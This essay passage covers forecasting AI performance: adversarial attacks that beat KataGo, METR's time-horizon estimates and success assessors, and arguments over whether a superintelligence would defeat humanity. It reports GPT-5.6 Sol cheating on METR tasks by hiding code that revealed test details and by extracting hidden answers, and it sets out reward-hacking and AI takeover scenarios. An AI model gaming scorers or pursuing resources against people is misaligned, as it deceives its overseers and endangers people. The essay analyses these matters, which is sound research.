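KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won steadily less often, and lost all 50 games against one later network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against that same network at 4,096 visits.

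Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more positions and a larger share of training games. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might struggle to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

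| Defended program | New adversary's strategy | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A ring with few stones inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

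In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position then forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The other attacks are all variations on the ring. People find each variation about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned about one didn't carry over reliably to the next.

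The defences did make attacks harder. The program from the nine rounds beat almost every earlier adversary when it searched enough. In each round, finding an attack took far more computing power than learning to stop it, and over all the rounds it took about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but they would first need a way to generate attacks with less computing power.

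They suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn to judge rings correctly. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network still had an "attack probability" of about 70% on 24 of the adversary's games. So self-play can't be the whole explanation, though human games may also contain too few large rings for a network to learn to judge them. The second network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, had an attack probability of about 24%. But these games were a fixed set, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that improving on a fixed set is much easier than resisting an adversary trained against the new network.

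The strongest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the latest version of KataGo would do. But every defence they tested had looked successful until someone trained a new adversary.

### Ratings and unfamiliar opponents

A rating reflects a program's results against the opponents it has met. Suppose a share $w_o$ of its games are against opponent $o$, and it has a probability $p_o$ of beating that opponent. Its average score, ignoring draws, is

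$$S = \sum_o w_o\,p_o$$

An opponent that it has never played has a share of zero, so losing to that opponent every time would not change $S$. Even if one game in 10,000 were against the ring attack and KataGo lost every such game, its average score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to detect in its rating. A high rating therefore supports a confident forecast only if the next opponent resembles the earlier ones.

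More games don't remove this limit. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game. The program came first in ten weekly standings and in every rating calculated from 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players, and it did significantly better than each of the two strongest humans. The paper defines "superhuman" by these results. They are good evidence that the program would beat the next strong player on the ladder, but they can't show how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

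One reply is that exposing KataGo's weaknesses took a search directed at one fixed program. The second adversary played about a million games and used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's whole training, while KataGo couldn't adapt. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. Lee Sedol had only five games to find a weakness in AlphaGo. Someone who had predicted in 2021 that KataGo would beat the next professional it played would almost certainly have been right.

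This reply is convincing for opponents who haven't studied the program, but much weaker once someone has done the search. Pelrine learned the strategy from the game records alone. The adversary also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs. People have since used the strategy against several other superhuman programs. Opponents who want to win can also choose how to play, so if a weakness is known and easy to use, its frequency in past games is a poor guide to how often the next opponent will try it.

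### What it would have taken to foresee the failure

Wang and colleagues could be sure in advance that KataGo had *some* weakness, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game with about $10^{172}$ positions. Predicting whether anyone could find and exploit one was harder.

For smaller games, a forecaster can check directly whether a program plays perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares programs trained by self-play with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp. It counts play as perfect only if the program picks an optimal move in every legal position, and notes that a program can win most of its games and still fail this test. The same check isn't possible for full-sized Go because nobody has an exact solution for it.

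The alternative is to search for the strategy that does best against the program, as training an adversary does. Training an early version of the second adversary took about 750 GPU-days, and it beat the patched KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. That is under 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, but vastly more than a forecast from two ratings needs. Training an adversary also requires access to the program, which someone predicting a match usually doesn't have.

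Checks that needed less computation would have been misleading. Wang and colleagues tried simple strategies such as playing around the edge, playing in a spiral and mirroring KataGo's moves. Playing around the edge won almost half its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of the strategies worked well once KataGo used four or more visits. KataGo's own estimates didn't help either, since their confidence was highest in the positions where it was about to lose. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a faster method called MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't require training an opponent.

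Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but its failure is only slight evidence that none does. Tseng and colleagues' attack using a long, thin ring won only 4% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 4,096 visits, even after the equivalent of nearly four years of computation on one processor. But the adversary from the ninth round beat the same program in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A forecaster who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the program was nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

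## Forecasting whether a language model will solve a task

Hardly anyone designs programming tasks to exploit a particular model, so a language model's past results should predict its success on the next task better than KataGo's record predicted the outcome of a game against an adversary.

Someone who has no idea what is wrong with a program can give a model an 80% chance of fixing it. The forecast is right if the model produces any answer that counts as correct. There could be thousands of different programs that do, and the forecaster doesn't have to know any of them. The forecaster's uncertainty is Vingean if they couldn't have fixed the program themselves.

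### Ability minus difficulty

Psychologists use item response theory to estimate how likely someone is to answer a test question correctly. In its simplest form, each person has an ability $\alpha$, each question has a difficulty $\theta$, and the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \theta)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and to 95% if it is three units higher. The Elo formula for chess has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty.

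Examiners usually estimate a question's difficulty from the results of people who have tried it, which doesn't help with a new question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length, in human time, of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

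Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures it. The current set has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times software engineers on a task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get enough valid times and used an expert's figure instead. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits the curve

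$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on tasks that take people $t$ minutes. The number $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $\beta$ sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon $h$ is the length at which the right side is zero, so we can also write the curve as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

with $k = \beta / \ln 2$.

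### A worked example

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR reads both figures off the same curve, so they determine its slope, $k$. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 137 minutes and 4 to 1 at 25 minutes, and the first length is 5.48 times the second. So $5.48^k = 4$, which makes $k$ about 0.815. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57.

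| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

Results are therefore hardest to predict for tasks at the 50% horizon. A forecaster could be 95% confident of success only on tasks that take a person less than 4 minutes, and 95% confident of failure only on tasks that take about 85 hours or more, far longer than any task METR used to fit the curve.

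In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% threshold doesn't address reliable performance, and that METR's graph has no figures for 95% or 99%. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives tasks of about 29 seconds for GPT-5, but this figure depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task. With the same 50% horizon, this would put the 99% horizon at 2 minutes and the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

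Two models can also rank differently at the 50% and 80% levels. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude 4 Opus had the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. On these figures, o3 was slightly more likely than Grok 4 to complete a short task and less likely to complete a long one.

Such differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its chance of completing a task that takes 2 hours 42 minutes could be from 35% to 65%. The estimates also change with the tasks used, but when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

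The forecaster also has to judge how long a new task would take a person. A forecaster who expects it to take 2 hours 17 minutes will give GPT-5 a 50% chance of solving it, but if the task would really take a quarter of that time, the curve gives 76%.

### Averages and single tasks

METR's results suggest that a model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is closer to solving half of them every time and the other half never than to having an even chance on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts, each by one model at one task. If the fitted curves were right and the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. A forecaster who knew which tasks suited a model could therefore do much better than one who knew only how long the tasks take people.

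Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve improved predictions on tasks not used in the fit. Most of the improvement was for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

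The time a task takes a person is a weaker guide to models' success in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this time had little to do with how well models understood videos, and a 2026 study that reached a similar conclusion for a broad range of paid work.

Forecasting from a known horizon takes almost no computation, but measuring the horizon takes a lot of work. METR has to time people on the tasks and then run each model on them several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that because METR's capacity is limited, it measures some models only after a delay and others not at all.

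### Programs that predict another model's success

An *assessor* is a program that predicts whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. Researchers usually train it on questions and a record of which ones the model got right. It can then give a probability of success for a new question before the model has tried it.

A simpler method is to use the model's average score, but this gives every question the same probability. Researchers therefore use a score called AUROC to measure how well an assessor separates successes from failures. If one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong are picked at random, AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

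Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for pairs of models and assessors. They used the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions. They turned the text of each question into numbers in four ways and trained three standard kinds of classifier on each version, which made 492 pairs. Most pairs scored close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7.

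A model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions a user could give to the model while keeping its error rate below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor did well, partly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share fell sharply at a limit of 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero with every assessor. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 questions from outside the training data, and different pairs did best there than on MMLU-Pro.

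Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better results by describing what each question demands. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that someone else has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The assessor used these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

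The ratings can also be used to draw a version of the success curve for each ability. A model's ability on a scale is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on a scale will probably fail a question that demands 4, even if it is strong on every other scale.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and compared their assessor with two that worked from the text of the question. One used embeddings (lists of numbers representing the words), and the other was a small language model that they trained to predict success. The table gives average AUROC scores, weighted toward the more accurate models.

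| What the assessor uses | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | 160 seconds on a laptop processor |
| A language model trained on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 300 hours on a graphics processor |

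The trained language model predicted success as well as the ratings did on familiar kinds of question, but less well on unfamiliar ones. The assessor that used embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks.

Part of the difference between 0.84 here and 0.7 in PredictaBoard probably comes from the questions rather than the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues' questions come from many benchmarks of very different difficulty, which should make it easier to tell successes from failures. Even the assessor with word embeddings reached 0.805 on them, while similar methods mostly scored near 0.5 on MMLU-Pro.

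The forecasts based on ratings were also well calibrated. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. A forecaster could therefore predict how many questions in a large batch a model would get right, even without knowing which ones.

But the scores fell most for the models trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC dropped from 0.85 on familiar kinds of question to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their set had too few very hard questions. Since o1 already answered 84% of the set correctly, newer models would probably leave even fewer failures to learn from.

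### The cost of a forecast compared with running the model

The four seconds of training are only a small part of the work. The researchers first had to run each model on thousands of questions to find out which ones it could answer. They also needed almost 290,000 ratings from a language model. Forecasting the result for a new question requires rating that question on up to 18 scales, which for a short question may well take more work than asking the model.

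The ratings make more sense when several models will get the same question, because one set of ratings works for all of them. They also make sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, or when the task would take a model hours. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales were enough for comparable accuracy. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings from GPT-4o to choose smaller sets of test questions, so researchers don't have to run a model on a whole benchmark.

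The assessors in PredictaBoard work from the text alone, so their forecasts take much less computation but are also much less accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave a proper comparison of computational requirements to later versions. They forbid assessors from using the model's answer, which avoids running a model that will predictably fail and prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor.

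### How well people predict a model's success

People seem to be bad at forecasting whether a language model will solve a task. Pacchiardi and colleagues review several experiments on this. In a forecasting challenge that Nicholas Carlini published in 2024, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting what GPT-4 could do. Vafa and colleagues found that people who had used a model overestimated how well it would do later, especially if the model was large and mistakes had serious consequences. Another group found that people's predictions became unreliable as the systems grew more capable.

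One likely reason is that people judge a model as they would a person. Someone who can solve a university mathematics problem can almost certainly add two numbers, but Zhou and colleagues point out that language models may solve very hard problems and still get some basic arithmetic wrong. Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's answer, which is hard to allow for when deciding whether to trust it.

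Reading a model's explanation may not help either. Steyvers and colleagues found that when a model explained why a statement was true, people still couldn't reliably tell whether it was, even if the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated. The explanation therefore didn't convey the information in those probabilities.

All of these experiments used models from before mid-2025, so people may be better or worse at predicting current ones. The experiments also don't show that people forecast less accurately than an assessor, since the two haven't forecast the same questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing them in future work.

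### Passing the scorer without doing the task

METR's curve gives the chance that a model will pass an automatic scorer. Passing usually means that the model has done the task, but sometimes a model finds a way to pass without doing it.

METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

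The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. The last column of the table assumes that the model's curve is as steep as GPT-5's.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance of success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 43% |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 77% |
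| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Over 90% |

METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 but behind Claude Mythos. METR also looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend, and concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

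The three horizons measure different things. Counting cheating as success gives the chance that the model will pass the scorer by any means. Counting it as failure gives the chance that the model will pass without METR catching it cheating. This may underestimate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, because it might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating runs is meant to estimate that ability, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

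A forecaster who wants to know whether the model will do the task needs one more probability. If work that fails the scorer is never acceptable, then

$$P(\text{done}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{done} \mid \text{pass})$$

The last factor can be well below 1 even without cheating. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If this rate applies, a model with an 80% chance of passing has a 40% chance of producing an acceptable change. Maintainers presumably also reject some human work that passes the tests, so the model's shortcomings don't explain the whole gap.

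A model that does the tasks and a model that tricks the scorer could have identical past scores, and a more capable model may be better at both. To predict that the task will get done, the forecaster needs evidence that the model is pursuing the task itself and not just a high score, as well as its past scores.

Getting that evidence requires examining how the model reached its results, which forecasting an outcome normally doesn't. Any cheating that METR missed still counted as success, even in the lowest estimate. METR worries that future models may learn to evade detection, in which case a fall in observed cheating wouldn't necessarily mean that models were cheating less.

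### Tasks that are too long or too open-ended to test

METR can estimate a horizon well only if its tests include tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a measurement that METR's David Rein called "extremely noisy." If the model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does, its chance of completing a 12-hour task could be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

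When METR fits a trend to its results, it leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* does the same. Extending the curve to longer tasks requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising with human time as it does within the current range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. A month-long task might be barely harder for a model than a week-long one, or far harder.

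In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer tasks, but their difficulty is measured partly by estimates of how long people would take.

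METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So even if a model can do a week's programming, a forecaster can't assume it will do well at a shorter task with no clear right answer.

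Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of other ways in which its original tests differ from ordinary work. The test tasks involve no other agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them rarely have severe consequences. A model that can try again after an error may do well in the tests but badly in a job where the first error can't be undone.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than the benchmarks suggest. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. These data are more relevant than a benchmark for forecasting research work at those companies. But employees choose which tasks to give a model, and they may give it harder ones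 as it improves. That would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the model's ability on any fixed set of tasks.

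## A superintelligence in conflict with humanity

METR can estimate a model's chance of finishing a task because it has watched models attempt many other tasks. No such record exists for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI still predict that humanity would lose, without claiming to know how.

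The book's online supplement compares a superintelligence with the chess engine Stockfish, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* According to the supplement, an AI acting in the world would likewise make unpredictable moves and predictably win. The smarter the AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

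In chess, the rules supply most of what this forecast needs. They define Stockfish's goal, give both sides the same pieces and let nobody else make a move. Stockfish's past games supply the rest. To predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, we need four premises instead:

1. **Opposed goals.** The superintelligence wants something that it can't have if people survive or stay in control.
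2. **Superior capability.** It is better than humanity at whatever decides the conflict, and not only at mathematics or programming.
3. **A winnable position.** It doesn't start with so little that no amount of skill would help.
4. **No equal opponent.** Nothing of comparable capability, such as another AI, takes humanity's side.

Someone who accepts all four premises can reasonably expect humanity to lose without knowing how. But the argument makes this outcome likely only if each premise is very likely. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. For that chance to reach 95%, each would need a chance of almost 99%. Humanity could also lose if some of the premises were false, for example in a war between two AIs, so these figures don't measure the total risk.

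Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. As the title indicates, he thinks the book's argument depends on open questions. Most other critics also dispute the premises, but two objections concern the inference drawn from them.

### Predicting a loss without a method

A beginner can expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing the winning moves, because they can look up its record. A superintelligence has no such record, so asking how it would win is a fair request for evidence about the premises. A plausible route to victory would at least show that the position is winnable. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the question as such a request. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6*, their chapter "We'd Lose" discusses how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need technology that the laws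 of physics forbid.

The physicist David Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, objects more generally that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew what people would discover next year would have discovered it already. He calls a forecast that depends on such discoveries prophecy. If a superintelligence won, it would presumably use knowledge that people lack, so on this view nobody can say how the conflict would end.

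Popper's argument closely resembles the one for Vinge's principle and has the same limit. It rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not predicting its effect. For example, a club player can predict that they will lose to Kasparov without being able to predict the ideas he will use.

In an online debate, a defender of Deutsch accepted this kind of prediction for chess. He thought that chess programs create no knowledge and that human players create only a little, in a narrow field. A novelist can likewise predict finishing a book before working out the whole plot. He denied that such predictions help with forecasts that depend on large amounts of new kinds of knowledge, arguing that the less we understand about how someone works, the less we can predict about their results.

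That concession narrows the dispute to whether a conflict over the whole world is enough like chess for us to predict the result without predicting the steps. To predict that humanity would lose, we have to assume that nobody will find a way to give the AI acceptable goals, or to keep control of it, in time. Deutsch's view seems most damaging to this assumption, because it is also a forecast about the growth of knowledge, though one that is easier to defend over a month than over a century.

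Deutsch also thinks that people are already universal thinkers, able to understand anything that any mind could. If he is right, an AI's advantage would lie in speed and memory. Humanity might not be much safer for it, since speed was also Deep Blue's only advantage over a person doing the same calculations by hand.

### What we can predict about an unknown goal

Even if a superintelligence is certain to reach its goal, we can't predict the outcome without knowing something about the goal. If the goal could be anything, knowing that the superintelligence will succeed doesn't rule out any outcome. The contestant facing ten doors had the same problem with an expert whose motives were unknown.

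The usual reply is that agents with very different final goals share many intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence?* explains it using an imaginary agent called Sia. Whatever Sia wants, she is more likely to get it if she survives and if nobody changes her desires, since she would stop pursuing it if they changed. Resources are also useful for almost any goal. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have no built-in interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal.

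We can also reason in reverse, from a result to the agent that produced it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it without knowing what it was for, because many different purposes could lead someone to build one.

Shared intermediate aims give us an outcome class, the set of futures where the AI controls most of the available resources. But this class includes futures in which people live very well, since an AI that wanted people to flourish would also want resources. To predict disaster, we also have to assume that the AI doesn't care about people, though it doesn't have to hate them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

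A superintelligence that cared about people even a little might spare them, since doing so could take only a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this possibility under *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They admit that people care slightly about all sorts of things. For example, they expect at least one reader of their book's parable about aliens with strong views on nests to bring forty-one stones indoors just to prove a point. But they doubt that AIs will acquire preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data, and they think that caring about people *in the right way* is a narrow target.

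*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* concedes that a superintelligence could value exactly what people need to flourish, but treats this as one possibility in an enormous space. The size of the space is little evidence of how likely that outcome is, because training doesn't choose goals at random. Similarly, there are far more ways to fill a page with nonsense than with sense, but most books make sense because nobody chooses the letters at random.

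Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a claim about what training does. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they accept that training on human writing makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but deny that the AI will therefore pursue kindness as people understand it. They mention that current systems seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic, which nobody intended. This is some evidence that training produces unintended aims, but much weaker evidence that a later system's aims would leave no room for people.

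A conflict might also end with people losing but surviving. Human conquerors have often spared the people they defeated in order to use their labour. That precedent is less reassuring if machines can do all the work more cheaply, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would almost never be the most efficient way to get anything a superintelligence wanted.

A different objection is that an AI may not have long-term goals. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, such as writing a program to a given specification, from long-term ones, such as running a country. They expect developers to train powerful AIs mostly on short-term goals. Suppose an AI is rewarded whenever its code passes a test, and is later allowed to write the tests too. It could deliberately write one bad test, accept a low reward now, and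 collect high rewards on later tasks. Barak and Edelman think it wouldn't, because its training rewarded success on each task separately rather than the total.

If Barak and Edelman are right, shared intermediate aims matter less, because a system that pursues only its current task has little use for a large stock of resources. But they allow that training on short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident. They also wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, had achieved little outside games. Models can now finish some programming tasks that take a person a working week. Those tasks are still short-term by their definition, but developers have a commercial reason to keep lengthening them.

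### Superior capability without a record

We can't use the Elo formula to predict the outcome of a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, because they have no past games from which to calculate ratings. Simulating the conflict would take at least as much computation as running the superintelligence.

If we define a superintelligence as something better than humanity at everything, including winning conflicts, the premise about capability is true by definition, but it is an open question whether anyone could build such a thing. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) instead defines it as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. This definition leaves open how far cognitive ability helps in a conflict.

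One comparison is with humans' dominance over other animals, which Barak and Edelman attribute largely to culture. They argue that people have the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors, or perhaps slightly smaller ones, yet the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was cleverer. A superintelligence would therefore have to outdo a whole civilisation, which is much harder than outdoing any one person.

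It would also start with much of what that civilisation has written down, which is far more than any one person could read. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens, or short pieces of text, in a year, and that future AIs will train on about a trillion. At that rate, a trillion tokens is 500,000 years of work, though they give the figure as 5 million.

An agent also doesn't have to be perfect to be far stronger than its opponents. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess puzzle in which an engine recommended a line of play as winning, but found that the line led to a draw after following it. Stockfish makes such mistakes and still easily beats every human player. KataGo's losses to an unusual strategy are a reason not to rely too heavily on superior capability when predicting success, but humanity might not get the chance to search for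 such a strategy against a superintelligence.

### Long-range strategy in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman accept that AIs will surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science. They think intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy, because more uncertainty remains the further ahead anyone tries to predict. A sophisticated model beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but far enough ahead neither does better than the historical average. They therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage over humans in engineering than in running a company.

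Their evidence includes the average scores of Swedish men on a cognitive test for army recruits, grouped by later occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
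| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

The table supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Among chief executives, those who run larger companies have higher scores, as we would expect if the ability helps. But companies also choose leaders for their contacts, confidence and experience, so the best scorers may never get the job. The differences between these groups are also small compared with the supposed gap between people and a superintelligence, so they can't show what happens that far outside the human range.

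A commenter on the essay, apparently a mathematician or someone who knew the field well, questioned its division of jobs. Richard Hamilton had a long-term plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and nobody could be sure the plan was useful until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. By contrast, many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians plan for the next election.

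Another commenter argued that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. If there were 200 independent strategies, each with a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 98%, even though each one would probably fail. But the strategies may not be independent. If all of them required the AI to run factories without human help, and there was only a 10% chance that it could, the chance that at least one works couldn't exceed 10%.

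### Chaos and the pinball example

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argue that this limits what any mind can predict, however intelligent. They give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days do worse than guessing from past records.

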